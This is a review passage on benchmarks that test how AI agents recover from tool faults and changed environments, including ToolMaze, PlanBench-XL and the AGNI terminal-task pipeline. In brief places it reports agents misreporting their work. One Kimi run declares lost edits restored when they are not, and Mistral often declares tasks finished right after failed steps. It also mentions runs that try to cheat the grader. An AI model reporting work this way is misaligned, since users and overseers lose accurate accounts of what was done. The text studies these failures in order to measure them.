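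Chen, Li and colleagues used SWIM to compare their new controller with a standard one when traffic doubled from 30 to 60 requests a second and the servers' other work also increased. Both controllers settled in two time steps, so settling time alone would not distinguish them. The error in the share of requests that timed out peaked at 1.6 percentage points with the new controller and 5.8 with the standard one, but the new controller used more servers. Neither settling time nor peak error includes the cost of those extra servers.

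They also replayed traffic from the 1998 football World Cup website. The new controller predicted a sudden surge in requests and started extra servers beforehand, while the other waited until the surge arrived and let more requests time out. Average satisfaction, a score that combines timeouts, cost and revenue, was 0.942 for the new controller and 0.910 for the other. An agent that tests a folder before starting work would avoid most of a dip in the same way. Its low loss would be useful to its user, but it would be evidence of good preparation, not of how well the agent handles a problem it failed to foresee.

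Gerostathopoulos, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *How do we Evaluate Self-adaptive Software Systems?*, reviewed ten years of full papers from the field's main conference. They found 140 experiments in 82 of the 126 papers. The test system SWIM appeared in three of those 82 papers and DeltaIoT in two, though both were new at the time, and 43 papers did not name the system they tested. Only 13 experiments used real-world data to represent users or the environment. The experiments measured 267 variables, of which 127 concerned time, such as response time, and only 13 concerned reliability.

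Researchers applied statistical tests in only 19 of the 140 experiments, and only nine of the 82 studies supplied everything needed to repeat the work. But the share of studies that compared a new method with at least one alternative rose from about half in 2011 to more than nine in ten in 2020. The review covers one conference and ends in 2020, but it suggests that tests of agents should use the field's measures and be more careful than its typical experiments.

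### Changes that nobody anticipated

Website designers expect traffic surges, but researchers disagree about whether a self-adaptive system can also handle changes its designers did not expect. In *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021) asked 51 researchers whether this is possible. Thirty-six thought it was, at least to some extent, and 15 did not. The sceptics argued that a system cannot monitor something nobody thought to monitor, or respond in ways nobody built into it. Most of the others hoped that methods such as machine learning would make it possible.

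These are the researchers' opinions from before capable language-model agents existed. Such agents weaken the second argument because they can write new commands for situations no engineer planned for. The first argument still partly holds. An agent can read almost any error message, but it gets none if its script discards them or a tool fails silently.

The respondents also disagreed about when a system counts as aware of a change. Some said that observing unexpected symptoms was enough, while others required the system to identify the cause. A test can avoid this dispute by recording both whether the system recognised the surprise and whether it diagnosed it. Which one an agent needs depends on the task. One respondent gave the example of a robot that may only need to know that it can no longer turn right, not why. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to save its file anywhere can avoid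 a folder that rejects the file, but an agent that must use that folder needs to know the cause.

### Language models in the control loop

Existing test systems are a poor fit for language models. According to *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the designers of these systems chose which observations to provide with traditional algorithms in mind. A conventional controller may need only a response time and a server count, while a language model could also use logs and documentation. Many of the test systems also lack a separate knowledge component, so researchers have to build extra interfaces before they can test a model.

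Li and colleagues add that evaluations of these systems usually score overall performance, which makes it hard to assess the language model's contribution. Testing the model alone is also difficult, because the same prompt can produce different answers and plans written in ordinary language are hard to grade. They mention using another language model as the judge, but note that models tend to score their own outputs higher.

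Pandey and colleagues nevertheless connected language models to SWIM. They wrote the goals into the prompt, including keeping response time under one second and using as few servers as possible. They also added a simple rule-based controller for emergencies. A second language model reviewed the logs and revised the first model's instructions. The table compares the four full versions of this system with the two best conventional controllers, Cobra and PLA, which use mathematical models to plan ahead. Total utility is SWIM's overall score.

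| Controller | Optional content shown | Late responses | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 95.1% | 6.2% | 5,445 |
| POLARIS with GPT-OSS | 89.1% | 5.4% | 5,406 |
| Cobra | 89.0% | 3.3% | 5,378 |
| PLA | 69.1% | 0.6% | 5,306 |
| POLARIS with Gemini Flash | 94.4% | 6.0% | 5,294 |
| POLARIS with Gemini Pro | 85.3% | 4.9% | 5,093 |

Only two of the four versions of Pandey and colleagues' system beat Cobra, the better one by about 1%, and all four produced more late responses than Cobra did. Pandey and colleagues still conclude that their system outperforms the conventional ones. They took the results for Cobra and PLA from an earlier study instead of running those controllers themselves. The results do show that language models from 2025 could roughly match specialised controllers without an engineer first building a detailed mathematical model of the website.

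The reviewing model seems to have made a large difference. When Pandey and colleagues removed it from the Gemini Flash version, total utility fell from 5,294 to 3,904 and late responses tripled to 18%. But total utility covers the whole run, so it doesn't measure how quickly or how fully each version recovered from a particular surge. SWIM also offers a controller only two kinds of adjustment, and the prompt stated what counted as a problem, advantages that an agent lacks when it finds an unexplained error in the middle of a long task.

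### Chaos engineering and open-world learning

Companies that run large online services often test recovery on the live service. In chaos engineering, engineers deliberately cause faults and check whether users are affected. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off servers at random. The engineers first choose a measure of normal operation, such as how many videos customers start each second, and predict that it will stay steady. They then cause a fault for a small share of traffic and compare it with traffic without the fault, which has the same role as the ordinary version in a pair of tasks.

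Koenig and colleagues mention MicroRes, a related tool that causes failures in services made of many small programs and examines how far the damage spreads to measures that users would notice. This approach is also useful for ranking surprises for agents, because a failed tool call matters much more when every later step depends on the result than when the agent can get the same data elsewhere.

Live systems contain complications that a tester might not think to simulate, but a confused agent with real permissions may delete files or change settings while trying to work around a fault. A copy of the live environment is usually safer, but it will lack some of these complications.

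Open-world learning researchers place agents in games and simulations and change the rules without telling them. *NovPhy*, for example, uses a version of the game Angry Birds. Researchers usually measure performance in the familiar environment, introduce a novelty at an unannounced point, and measure performance again. Because they know when they introduced the novelty, they can also measure how long the agent took to detect it and how often it raised a false alarm beforehand. Tests of recovery should count false alarms, because an agent that suspects every tool may handle surprises well but waste hours on ordinary tasks.

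These agents often play many more rounds after the change, so they can learn by trial and error. But an agent that encounters something unexpected three hours into a task may have only one attempt, so recovering slowly over hundreds of rounds is weak evidence that an agent would finish such a task.

Comparing performance before and after the change can also mislead if the new environment is harder. If a game's gravity doubles, even an agent that knows about it may score lower than before. One remedy is to also test agents that know about the change from the start. For the read-only folder, this means adding a third version of the task, in which the instructions mention that the disk is read-only. If the agent succeeds when told and fails when not told, it probably has trouble noticing or diagnosing the problem. If it succeeds only on the ordinary version, it probably doesn't know how to work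 around a read-only disk.

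## Experiments that make tools fail

The most direct way to surprise an agent at a known moment is to break one of its tools. Researchers place a program between the agent and the tool that passes most calls through but returns an error or a wrong result for chosen ones. This technique, called fault injection, is also the basis of chaos engineering. Fault injection makes paired tasks easy to produce, because researchers can run the same task again with the faults turned off.

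### How ToolMaze plants a fault

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark with 270 simulated tools for jobs such as checking share prices, booking flights and adjusting lights. Each tool takes its answers from a fixed table, so it behaves the same way in every run.

They built the tasks backwards. A language model first selected tools and arranged them in a graph, in which arrows show where one tool needs another's output. Software then listed every valid route through the graph, and only afterwards did a language model write a user's request to fit it. There are 400 tasks, in four groups of 100:

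- Tasks with a single route, which take about five tool calls.
- Tasks with two routes, where one tool can replace another tool or a short series of them.
- Tasks with two routes that use entirely different series of tools at one point.
- Tasks with several such choices, which take about 11 calls and have six valid routes on average.

Each task comes in an ordinary version and four versions with faults, which makes 2,000 in total. A fault is either explicit or silent, and either temporary (it affects only the first call) or permanent. When several tools can do the same step, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, and the others still work. The agent therefore can't avoid the fault by luck, and it still has a working route unless the task had only one to begin with.

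### Recovery rate and recovery cost

Zhu, Ma and colleagues calculate the recovery rate only from runs that met the fault:

recovery rate = runs that met the fault and responded validly ÷ runs that met the fault

A valid response is to retry after a temporary fault, switch to another route after a permanent one, or stop if no route is left.

Suppose an agent has to find a colleague's address, look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. The price tool fails on the first call. In two of ten runs, the agent gets stuck on the address and never calls the price tool. In the other eight, the call fails, and in five of those the agent tries again and gets the price. The recovery rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. In one of those five runs, the agent then emails the wrong person. The formula still counts that run as a recovery, but the agent completes the task in only four of the ten runs.

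Recovery cost measures wasted effort. If c is the number of calls the agent makes after the faulty response, c* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and s is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failed one, then the cost of a run that met the fault is:

cost = 1 − s × c* / max(c, c*)

In the example, the agent needs three more calls: the price again, the conversion and the email. If it makes three, the cost is 0. If it makes five, the cost is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and if it fails the task, the cost is 1. Suppose two of the four successful runs took three calls and two took five. The costs of the eight runs then add up to 4.8.

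Zhu, Ma and colleagues divide this total by all ten runs, which gives 0.48. Dividing by the eight runs that reached the fault would give 0.60. An agent can therefore look efficient by failing before it reaches the fault. This seems to have happened in their data. On tasks with a substitute tool and a permanent explicit error, Qwen3.5-397B completed 39 of 100 tasks at an average cost of 0.24, while GLM-5.1 completed 67 at an average cost of 0.28. Since every failed run that reached the fault has a cost of 1, at least 37 of Qwen's 61 failed runs must never have reached it.

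### What the agents recovered from

The table shows average recovery rates for nine models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The instructions in these runs warned that tools might fail.

| Fault | Example of the tool's response | Valid recovery | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, temporary | "Service Temporarily Unavailable", once | Try again | 81% |
| Explicit, permanent | "Tool Permanently Removed", every time | Take another route, or stop if there is none | 38% |
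| Silent, temporary | A stock count of −5, once | Notice the problem and try again | 28% |
| Silent, permanent | A stock count of −5, every time | Notice the problem, then take another route or stop | 18% |

Making a fault silent reduced the recovery rate by 54 percentage points for temporary faults and 21 for permanent ones, or 37 on average. Agents recovered from few permanent faults even with an error message, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that they detect permanent faults better.

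The warning helped some models a lot. It told the agent to check whether results were coherent, mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and instructed it to stop and report the problem if nothing did. With a temporary explicit error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of tasks without the warning and 75.5% with it, close to its 77% on ordinary tasks. Claude could evidently retry a failed call but often didn't unless prompted. On temporary silent faults, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success from 7% to 43%, while MiniMax-M2.7 stayed at 9%.

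Some of the improvement came from stopping rather than from finding another route, which an average over all the tasks doesn't show. The warning raised GPT-5.5's recovery rate from 19% to 86% on single-route tasks with a permanent explicit error, where stopping is the only valid response. Its rate fell from 11% to 5% on tasks where it could have switched to a different series of tools. Claude's rate rose by 10 to 12 points on all four kinds of task, so it also got better at finding other routes.

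The harness can also give advice when a tool fails. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tests software that adds guidance to explicit error messages. On ToolMaze, the added guidance raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for a group of smaller models and 10.5 points for a group of larger ones. On tasks with a temporary explicit error, Qwen3-8B's pass rate rose from 3% to 43%. A low score on ToolMaze therefore partly reflects how the harness's error messages are worded.

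### Does recovery improve more slowly with model size?

Zhu, Ma and colleagues claim that recovery improves 3.66 times more slowly with model size than ordinary task success. They fitted straight lines to the results of six open models and found that, for each tenfold increase in size, ordinary success rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that larger models don't acquire automatically.

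The ordinary success rate covers every run, but the recovery rate leaves out runs that broke down before the fault. Weak models have more of these early breakdowns, and their remaining runs are probably on easier tasks. This would inflate small models' recovery rates and make recovery seem to improve less with model size. It is fairer to compare task success with and without faults. Refitting the published averages, using model sizes that reproduce both original slopes, shows success on tasks with faults rising by about 9 points per tenfold increase in model size, which is half as fast as ordinary success rather than a quarter as fast.

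The average also combines faults that behave differently. For temporary explicit errors, the slope is only about 1 point, largely because the two smallest models already recover 80% of the time. For the other three faults, the slope is between 4 and 8 points. Six models are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. Removing DeepSeek-V4-Pro lowers the recovery slope to about 1 point and raises the ratio to about 19.

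The claim still has some support. Larger models completed more tasks both with and without faults, but the proportion lost to faults showed no trend with size. Each of the six models completed between 40% and 60% as many tasks with faults as without them. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in two older model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where larger models scored higher but were no more resilient when a tool failed.

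### Finding another route

Wang, Hager and colleagues had agents answer 830 questions about databases by searching a library of 4,450 functions. Every question had at least two separate solutions. In the version with faults, the first function an agent tried for the solution stopped working, and the agent received an error message with advice to try a different one. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o. The five main models lost between 37% and 45% of the accuracy they had without faults.

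These agents received a message describing what had gone wrong, so they didn't have to work it out. Their main difficulty was finding a replacement. In more than half of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers removed the search and listed only the necessary functions in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy.

Newer models have trouble with this too. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools. GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% correctly in the ordinary setting, about 30% when faults left a single route, and 11.4% when they left only the longest route. The fall from 51.9% to 11.4% overstates the effect of the faults, because the agent also had a longer task to complete, and accuracy generally fell on tasks with longer solutions even when nothing was broken. To separate the two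 effects, a tester could offer only the longest route from the start, with no broken tools.

The faults in PlanBench-XL also appear early. When an agent searches for a tool that the researchers have blocked, it finds a faulty substitute, so it never has a working version to rely on. This tests whether an agent can plan around bad tools more than whether it can abandon a plan that had been working. Persistence alone didn't help much, as most models gained less than 5 points when Liu and colleagues told them up to five times to keep exploring after a wrong answer.

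Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, tested whether agents fail because they don't understand the fault or because they run out of attempts. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks with faults such as outdated documentation, lost arguments and conflicting sources. The best of 12 models solved 51.3%. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored 35 to 50 points lower with the faults than with working tools. After a failure, ten extra rounds of interaction raised scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short explanation of the problem raised them by 25.5 to 35.5.

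Diagnosis therefore seems to be the main obstacle in ToolBench-X, whereas in *Hell or High Water* it was the search for alternatives. The results are compatible, because an agent doesn't need to diagnose a failure when the error message names the broken function. But some of the explanations may have suggested a remedy as well as identifying the problem, since Tian and colleagues also call them recovery hints.

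*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) injects faults at random into about one in six tool calls. Its 20 tasks are short, such as booking a meeting or the cheapest flight. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 explicit errors, compared with 35 of 52 for an agent that also reflects on its failures. Gupta concludes that the simpler design recovers better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Random faults are more like those in ordinary use than planned faults are, but two agents rarely meet the same faults at the same steps.

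The five benchmarks differ in ways that make their scores impossible to compare directly.

| Benchmark | What fails | Does a route remain? | What the grader scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, Zhu, Ma and colleagues | A planned step, explicitly or silently, once or permanently | Yes, except after permanent faults on single-route tasks | Task success, recovery rate and recovery cost |
| *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues | The first function tried, with an explicit error | Always | The final answer |
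| PlanBench-XL, Liu and colleagues | Tools on some of the valid routes, through errors, wrong values or misleading substitutes | Always, but sometimes only the longest | The final answer, which must come from a valid tool result |
| ToolBench-X, Tian and colleagues | Documentation, arguments, execution, output format or agreement between sources | Always | The final answer or the recorded end state |
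| ReliabilityBench, Gupta | Random calls, through timeouts, rate limits, and partial, outdated or reformatted data | Not guaranteed, as retrying cannot fix some faults | The end state, over two runs |

### Silent failures

In PlanBench-XL's comparison of single kinds of fault, all four models tested did worst with silent failures, even though some of the wrong values were absurd, such as a refund status of "tuna". Liu and colleagues kept the broken tools and the remaining route the same and changed only what the broken tools returned.

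ToolMaze's silent faults are meant to be just as easy to spot. The language model that wrote them had instructions to make each one obvious to a human or an AI, for example by giving an end date before the start date. Some may be less obvious than intended. One suggested fault places Beijing in the wrong time zone, which a careful person could miss. Another leaves out a booking's confirmation number, which might look like a quirk of the tool.

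Real silent failures can be impossible to detect from the response alone. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examined 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces that programs use to request data. Eleven failed silently on at least one plausible mistake. Ten ignored a filter with a slightly wrong name and returned the count for the unfiltered search, which in one case was 691 times too large. The response had the usual success code, and nothing in it looked wrong.

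Further queries can expose such a fault. Suppose a database holds 120 samples from 2024, and a search for the human samples among them returns 120. The agent can then search for the 2024 samples that are not human. If the filter works, the two counts add up to 120. If the database ignores the filter, the second search also returns 120, and the counts add up to 240.

Few agents did anything like this unprompted. Dip and colleagues asked agents to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, and made the catalogue mishandle the conditions silently. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 74% of these runs on average. The strongest of three newer models on ordinary tasks was the most easily misled:

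| Model | Correct on ordinary tasks | Wrong count after a silent fault |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85% | 59% |

Recognising the fault was often not enough either. When the harness ran the extra queries and warned the open models that a count had failed the check, they still gave a wrong count in 70% of runs, and 40% of those wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong counts fell to 18%. In terms of the six stages, these agents observed the problem but kept to the original plan, perhaps because they thought the task required a number.

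Dip and colleagues' solution, SilentGuard, withholds any count that fails the check instead of leaving that decision to the model. Wrong answers from the open models fell to 1.7%, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. SilentGuard isn't recovery, because it protects the user from a false number without completing the task.

Agents did recover in another of their experiments, which gave them documentation for nine real databases with one filter name changed. The open models answered 92% of questions correctly with accurate documentation and 3.5% with the altered version. When the harness rejected any filter name that the database didn't officially support, correct answers rose to 71%. The agents could fix the mistake once they were alerted to it, so most of the loss came from the lack of a warning rather than the difficulty of the fix.

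An agent can also get past a silent fault without noticing it. Dip and colleagues ran ToolMaze with a harness that sent every call twice and kept only the second response. The open models completed 60% of tasks with temporary silent faults this way, compared with 48% with SilentGuard. This works because the fault disappears after one call. It would be reckless in real use, since it would also repeat bookings, payments and messages.

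### What fault injection can and cannot show

Fault injection gives good evidence about causes because researchers choose the fault and the step where it occurs. If success falls across many paired runs, the fault is almost certainly responsible. Researchers can also change one feature at a time. In ToolMaze, for example, the same step fails with an error message in one version and silently in another. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) uses 80 ToolMaze tasks to test warnings about suspicious results, and runs each task with and without the warnings in random order. Researchers still need repeated runs to confirm small differences. Zhu, Ma and colleagues report two scores for each model on the ordinary tasks, apparently with the same prompt, and these differ by up to 3.5 points.

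As with planted bugs, the results are weaker evidence about how agents will cope in practice. ToolMaze draws its faults from a preset list of 21 error messages and nine kinds of corrupted result. A system prepared for one list of faults can do poorly on another. For example, the fixed rules in the guidance layer from *Same Error, Different Recovery* gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. An average over ToolMaze's four kinds of fault also gives each the same weight, though a real service might time out every day and return an impossible value once a year.

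The runs are also short. ToolMaze's tasks need 5 to 15 tool calls and ReliabilityBench's typically need 2 to 5, so an agent that encounters a fault has little work to repeat. None of these benchmarks includes a tool that starts returning wrong values hours into a task.

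## Experiments that break the assumption behind a successful run

A tester can watch an agent succeed, work out what its success relied on, and break that. A fault from a preset list may miss what a particular agent depends on. This matters most in a terminal, where agents type commands into a computer and can solve the same task in many ways.

Software testers had a version of this idea before language-model agents existed. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) describes lineage-driven fault injection, which starts from a request that a system answered correctly. The method traces which components contributed to the answer, then works backwards to find the failures that could have prevented it. Testers cause those failures instead of trying every combination of failures.

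Tracing software can record which components a service used, but agents rarely state their assumptions. Singh and colleagues therefore used a language model to infer them from trajectories. Their pipeline, AGNI, published in September 2026, produced the blocked nohup command and the re-encoded log files described earlier.

### How AGNI builds a pair of tasks

In one of the ordinary tasks, the agent must pack two files, app.log and error.log, into an archive without folder names. It must then extract error.log and record its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents. Agents normally create the archive with the tar command.

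GPT-5.5 first attempts each ordinary task eight times. AGNI discards a task if all eight runs fail, because a surprise cannot lower a score of zero. GPT-5.5 then reads the trajectories, the grader and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind the approach it sees, with evidence for each. These assumptions concern what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what it may do, and how commands behave. In the archive task, the old approach assumed that tar stores filenames as given.

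Next, GPT-5.5 proposes five changes for each suitable kind of assumption. It drops near-duplicates and changes that look impractical or unlikely to alter the agent's behaviour. It then builds the most promising ones and writes an adapted solution for each. For the archive task, it set the environment variable TAR_OPTIONS so that tar adds raw/ to the start of every filename. The archive then contains raw/error.log, and a command that looks for error.log finds nothing. The instruction and the grader's requirements stay the same.

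AGNI keeps a changed task only if it passes all of these checks:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The adapted solution passes the grader | Impossible tasks |
| The original reference solution fails | Changes that make no difference |
| At least one of eight new GPT-5.5 runs passes | Tasks that are solvable only by someone who knows the change |
| Successful runs differ from the old ones in the expected way | Surprises that agents pass without responding to them |
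| Every passing run adapts legitimately, and no run tries to cheat | Tasks that reward fooling the grader |

GPT-5.4-mini found the unexpected raw/ prefix in two runs of the changed archive task. In one run, it identified an inherited setting as a possible cause, cleared TAR_OPTIONS, rebuilt the archive and checked the names before extracting the file. That run passed all four tests. In the other, it repeated the same archive command, got the same prefix and stopped. That run failed three of the four tests.

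The ordinary tasks come from three sets, ET-eval, TB-Lite and TB-2. ET-eval draws on tasks from *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to write them and kept those that OpenAI's o3 solved at least once in 16 tries. TB-Lite draws on 100 tasks that Harbor's *openthoughts-tblite* describes as calibrated for difficulty. TB-2 draws on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks people wrote and checked by hand, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

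AGNI produced 892 valid pairs from these sources. Singh and colleagues selected 345 of them, ranging from easy to hard tasks and from mild to severe surprises. The average adaptation gap therefore depends partly on which pairs they selected, so comparing agents on the same pairs is more informative than the average itself.

### The adaptation gap and the disclosure gain

Besides the two versions in each pair, Singh and colleagues ran a third in which the instruction disclosed the change. A language model wrote a note of two to six sentences about what was unusual in the environment, with orders not to suggest a fix. For the archive task, such a note could explain that TAR_OPTIONS adds raw/ to filenames, but not that the agent should clear it. The third success rate adds two measures to the adaptation gap:

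disclosure gain = success with the surprise disclosed − success with the surprise undisclosed

recovered fraction = disclosure gain ÷ adaptation gap

On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 94.5% of ordinary runs and 61.9% of runs with a surprise, an adaptation gap of 32.6 percentage points. If disclosure raised its success to 85%, the disclosure gain would be 23.1 points and the recovered fraction would be 23.1/32.6, or 71%. Recovered fractions ranged from 59.2% to 82.1% across the study's models, so GPT-5.4-mini's disclosure gain was between 19 and 27 points and its success with disclosure was between 81% and 89%.

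### How much success the agents lost

Singh and colleagues tested seven models in the same harness, with five runs of each task. Average success fell on all three sets.

| Task set | Pairs | Ordinary success | Success with the surprise | Adaptation gap | Share of success retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-eval | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% | 31 points | 63% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26 points | 59% |
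| TB-2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16 points | 71% |

The last column is the success rate with the surprise divided by the ordinary success rate. Agents kept a smaller share of their ordinary success on TB-Lite than on ET-eval, even though the gap was smaller on TB-Lite. Their ordinary success rate was lower on TB-Lite, and the gap cannot exceed that rate. Difficult tasks therefore tend to produce small gaps even when surprises ruin most of the runs that would have succeeded.

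Results on ET-eval for five of the models show how poorly ordinary success predicted success with a surprise.

| Model | Ordinary success | Success with the surprise | Adaptation gap | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 points | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.2 points | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 points | 37% |
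| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 points | 49% |

The other two models, GPT-5.5 and Mistral-Large-3, averaged about 81% and 49% between them.

GPT-5.4-mini led these five models on ordinary tasks but fell more than 12 points behind Kimi and DeepSeek when the environment changed. GPT-OSS-120B beat Grok on ordinary tasks but trailed it on changed ones. If success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 40 points, an average over 140 tasks has a standard error of about 3.4 points. On that assumption, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi are practically tied on ordinary tasks, but Kimi is clearly better on changed ones. Grok's 6-point lead over GPT-OSS-120B on changed tasks is less certain, although Grok clearly lost less of its ordinary success.

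Scores also depend on how much the model reasons before it acts. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its ordinary success by 9 points and its success with surprises by 20. But Kimi did best with surprises at medium effort and lost 4 points at high effort. The main comparison mixes these settings, with GPT-5.4-mini at high effort and DeepSeek and Grok not reasoning, so the rankings apply to particular configurations. Reasoning doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because DeepSeek retained the largest share of its success without reasoning.

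### What disclosure recovered

Disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average. Applying that share to the average gap of 31 points on ET-eval suggests that agents lost roughly 22 points because they didn't know about the change, and the other 9 because the changed environment was harder to work in.

This test is cleaner than the one in ToolBench-X, where the explanations may have given away remedies. AGNI's notes were meant to contain no remedies, so most of the agents' losses apparently came from missing information rather than an inability to act on it. However, better noticing and diagnosis would probably gain less than 22 points, because an agent told about the change can plan for it from the beginning, while one that has to discover it has already used some of its limited turns on the wrong plan.

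### Recognising a change without dealing with it

Singh and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to label every step of the changed ET-eval runs by stage of recovery. As agents, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised surprises equally often but differed greatly in what they did next.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Runs that diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
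| Runs that revised the plan successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Runs that retried a failed approach at least once | 9.8% | 40.7% |
| Success after a revision that followed a diagnosis | 96% | 64% |
| Success after a revision without a diagnosis | 68% | 20% |

Grok lost 25 points between recognition and diagnosis and another 8 between diagnosis and revision. Once it had diagnosed the change and cleared the obstacle, it finished 64% of the time, not far below its 72% on ordinary tasks. This suggests its main weakness was working out what had gone wrong, although the runs that cleared the obstacle may have been on easier tasks.

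Two runs of Kimi on a TB-2 task show that an agent can recognise a change and still fail. The task was to restore lost edits to a website, including an updated biography, from the history kept by the version-control program Git. In the changed version, Git reused an old decision to keep the previous biography and marked the conflict as resolved. Both runs read the file and saw the old text. One retrieved the update from the history, while the other accepted that the conflict was resolved and declared the edits restored.

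The models that adapted best also worked a little longer when the environment behaved unexpectedly. GPT-5.5, Kimi and DeepSeek averaged 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns, while GPT-OSS-120B, Grok and Mistral averaged less than one. Some runs stopped too early. Mistral declared the task finished straight after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of its runs, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5.

The results suggest a link between diagnosis and success, but may overstate it. The judging model was shown whether each run had passed. It was told not to infer a diagnosis from a pass, but it may still have been more likely to find one in successful runs. Grok ran without a reasoning mode, so it may also have had fewer chances to state a diagnosis that it acted on.

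### Training on changed environments

The study also tested whether training improves recovery, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The main method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that runs the model several times on each task and reinforces the behaviour in the more successful runs. The other method, from *ECHO* (2026), also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print.

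Singh and colleagues compared three training sets of 8,000 tasks each. The first contained only ordinary tasks. The second contained 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others. The third, the paired set, contained the ordinary and changed versions of the same 4,000 tasks. The table shows how Qwen3-8B performed after training on each set. It was tested on ET-eval, which shared no tasks with the training sets.

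| Training | Ordinary success | Success with the surprise | Adaptation gap | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29 points | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 46 points | 20% |
| ECHO, ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42 points | 38% |
| GRPO, unpaired changes | 56.2% | 27.6% | 29 points | 49% |
| GRPO, paired changes | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30 points | 49% |

Ordinary training improved the model's success on both versions but widened the gap between them. Training on changed environments returned the gap to about its original size, with much higher success on both versions and no loss on ordinary tasks. Pairing the tasks raised success with surprises by only 2 points.

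The share retained shows whether resilience changed, which the gap alone does not. Under GRPO on ordinary tasks, the share stayed at 20%, so the model gained general skill but became no more resilient. ECHO nearly doubled the share, even though the gap grew. It also succeeded on tasks with surprises almost as often as GRPO trained on such tasks. Learning to predict terminal output may help a model notice unexpected output sooner, but the study did not test this explanation.

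For Qwen3-14B, training on paired tasks instead of ordinary ones raised success with surprises from 24.6% to 35.5% and narrowed the gap from 41 to 32 points. The benefit carried over only weakly to TB-Lite, where Qwen3-8B's success with surprises rose from 2.7% to 5.0%. AGNI generated the changes in both the training and the test tasks, so the models may have adapted to the kinds of surprise that GPT-5.5 tends to produce.

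Another experiment required Qwen3-8B to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding the labels to the prompt of the model trained on paired tasks raised its success rate on tasks with surprises from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with the labels from the start raised the rate to 37.9%.

Rewarding particular behaviours worked less well. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it had labelled a command as diagnosis or revision. The model then used one of these labels within two commands of a failure 88.2% of the time, up from 31.5%, but failed commands rose from 17% to 41% of all commands and success with surprises fell to 25.1%. Another scheme rewarded checking the result. The model checked its final work in 87% of runs, up from 49%, but success barely changed. How often an agent appears to diagnose or verify is therefore a poor measure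 of whether it recovers.

### One model in every role

GPT-5.5 solved the original tasks, proposed the changes, built and filtered them, judged the trajectories and rated how realistic the surprises were. These roles could bias its score in either direction. Many of the surprises break assumptions it made in its own runs, which should make them harder for it. But AGNI discarded every surprise that GPT-5.5 failed to overcome in eight tries, and did not do the same for the other models. The researchers also used GPT-5.4-mini's success rates to sort the pairs by difficulty before testing that model on them.

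The surprises were at least relevant to the other models. Every model touched the changed part of the environment in more than 90% of runs on each set, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it. But touching the same file or command doesn't make the change equally difficult for every model. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of training environments built around one model's failures, arguing that difficulty estimated from a single model partly measures that model's weaknesses. AGNI's tasks may also become outdated quickly, because a later model may not share GPT-5.5's assumptions.

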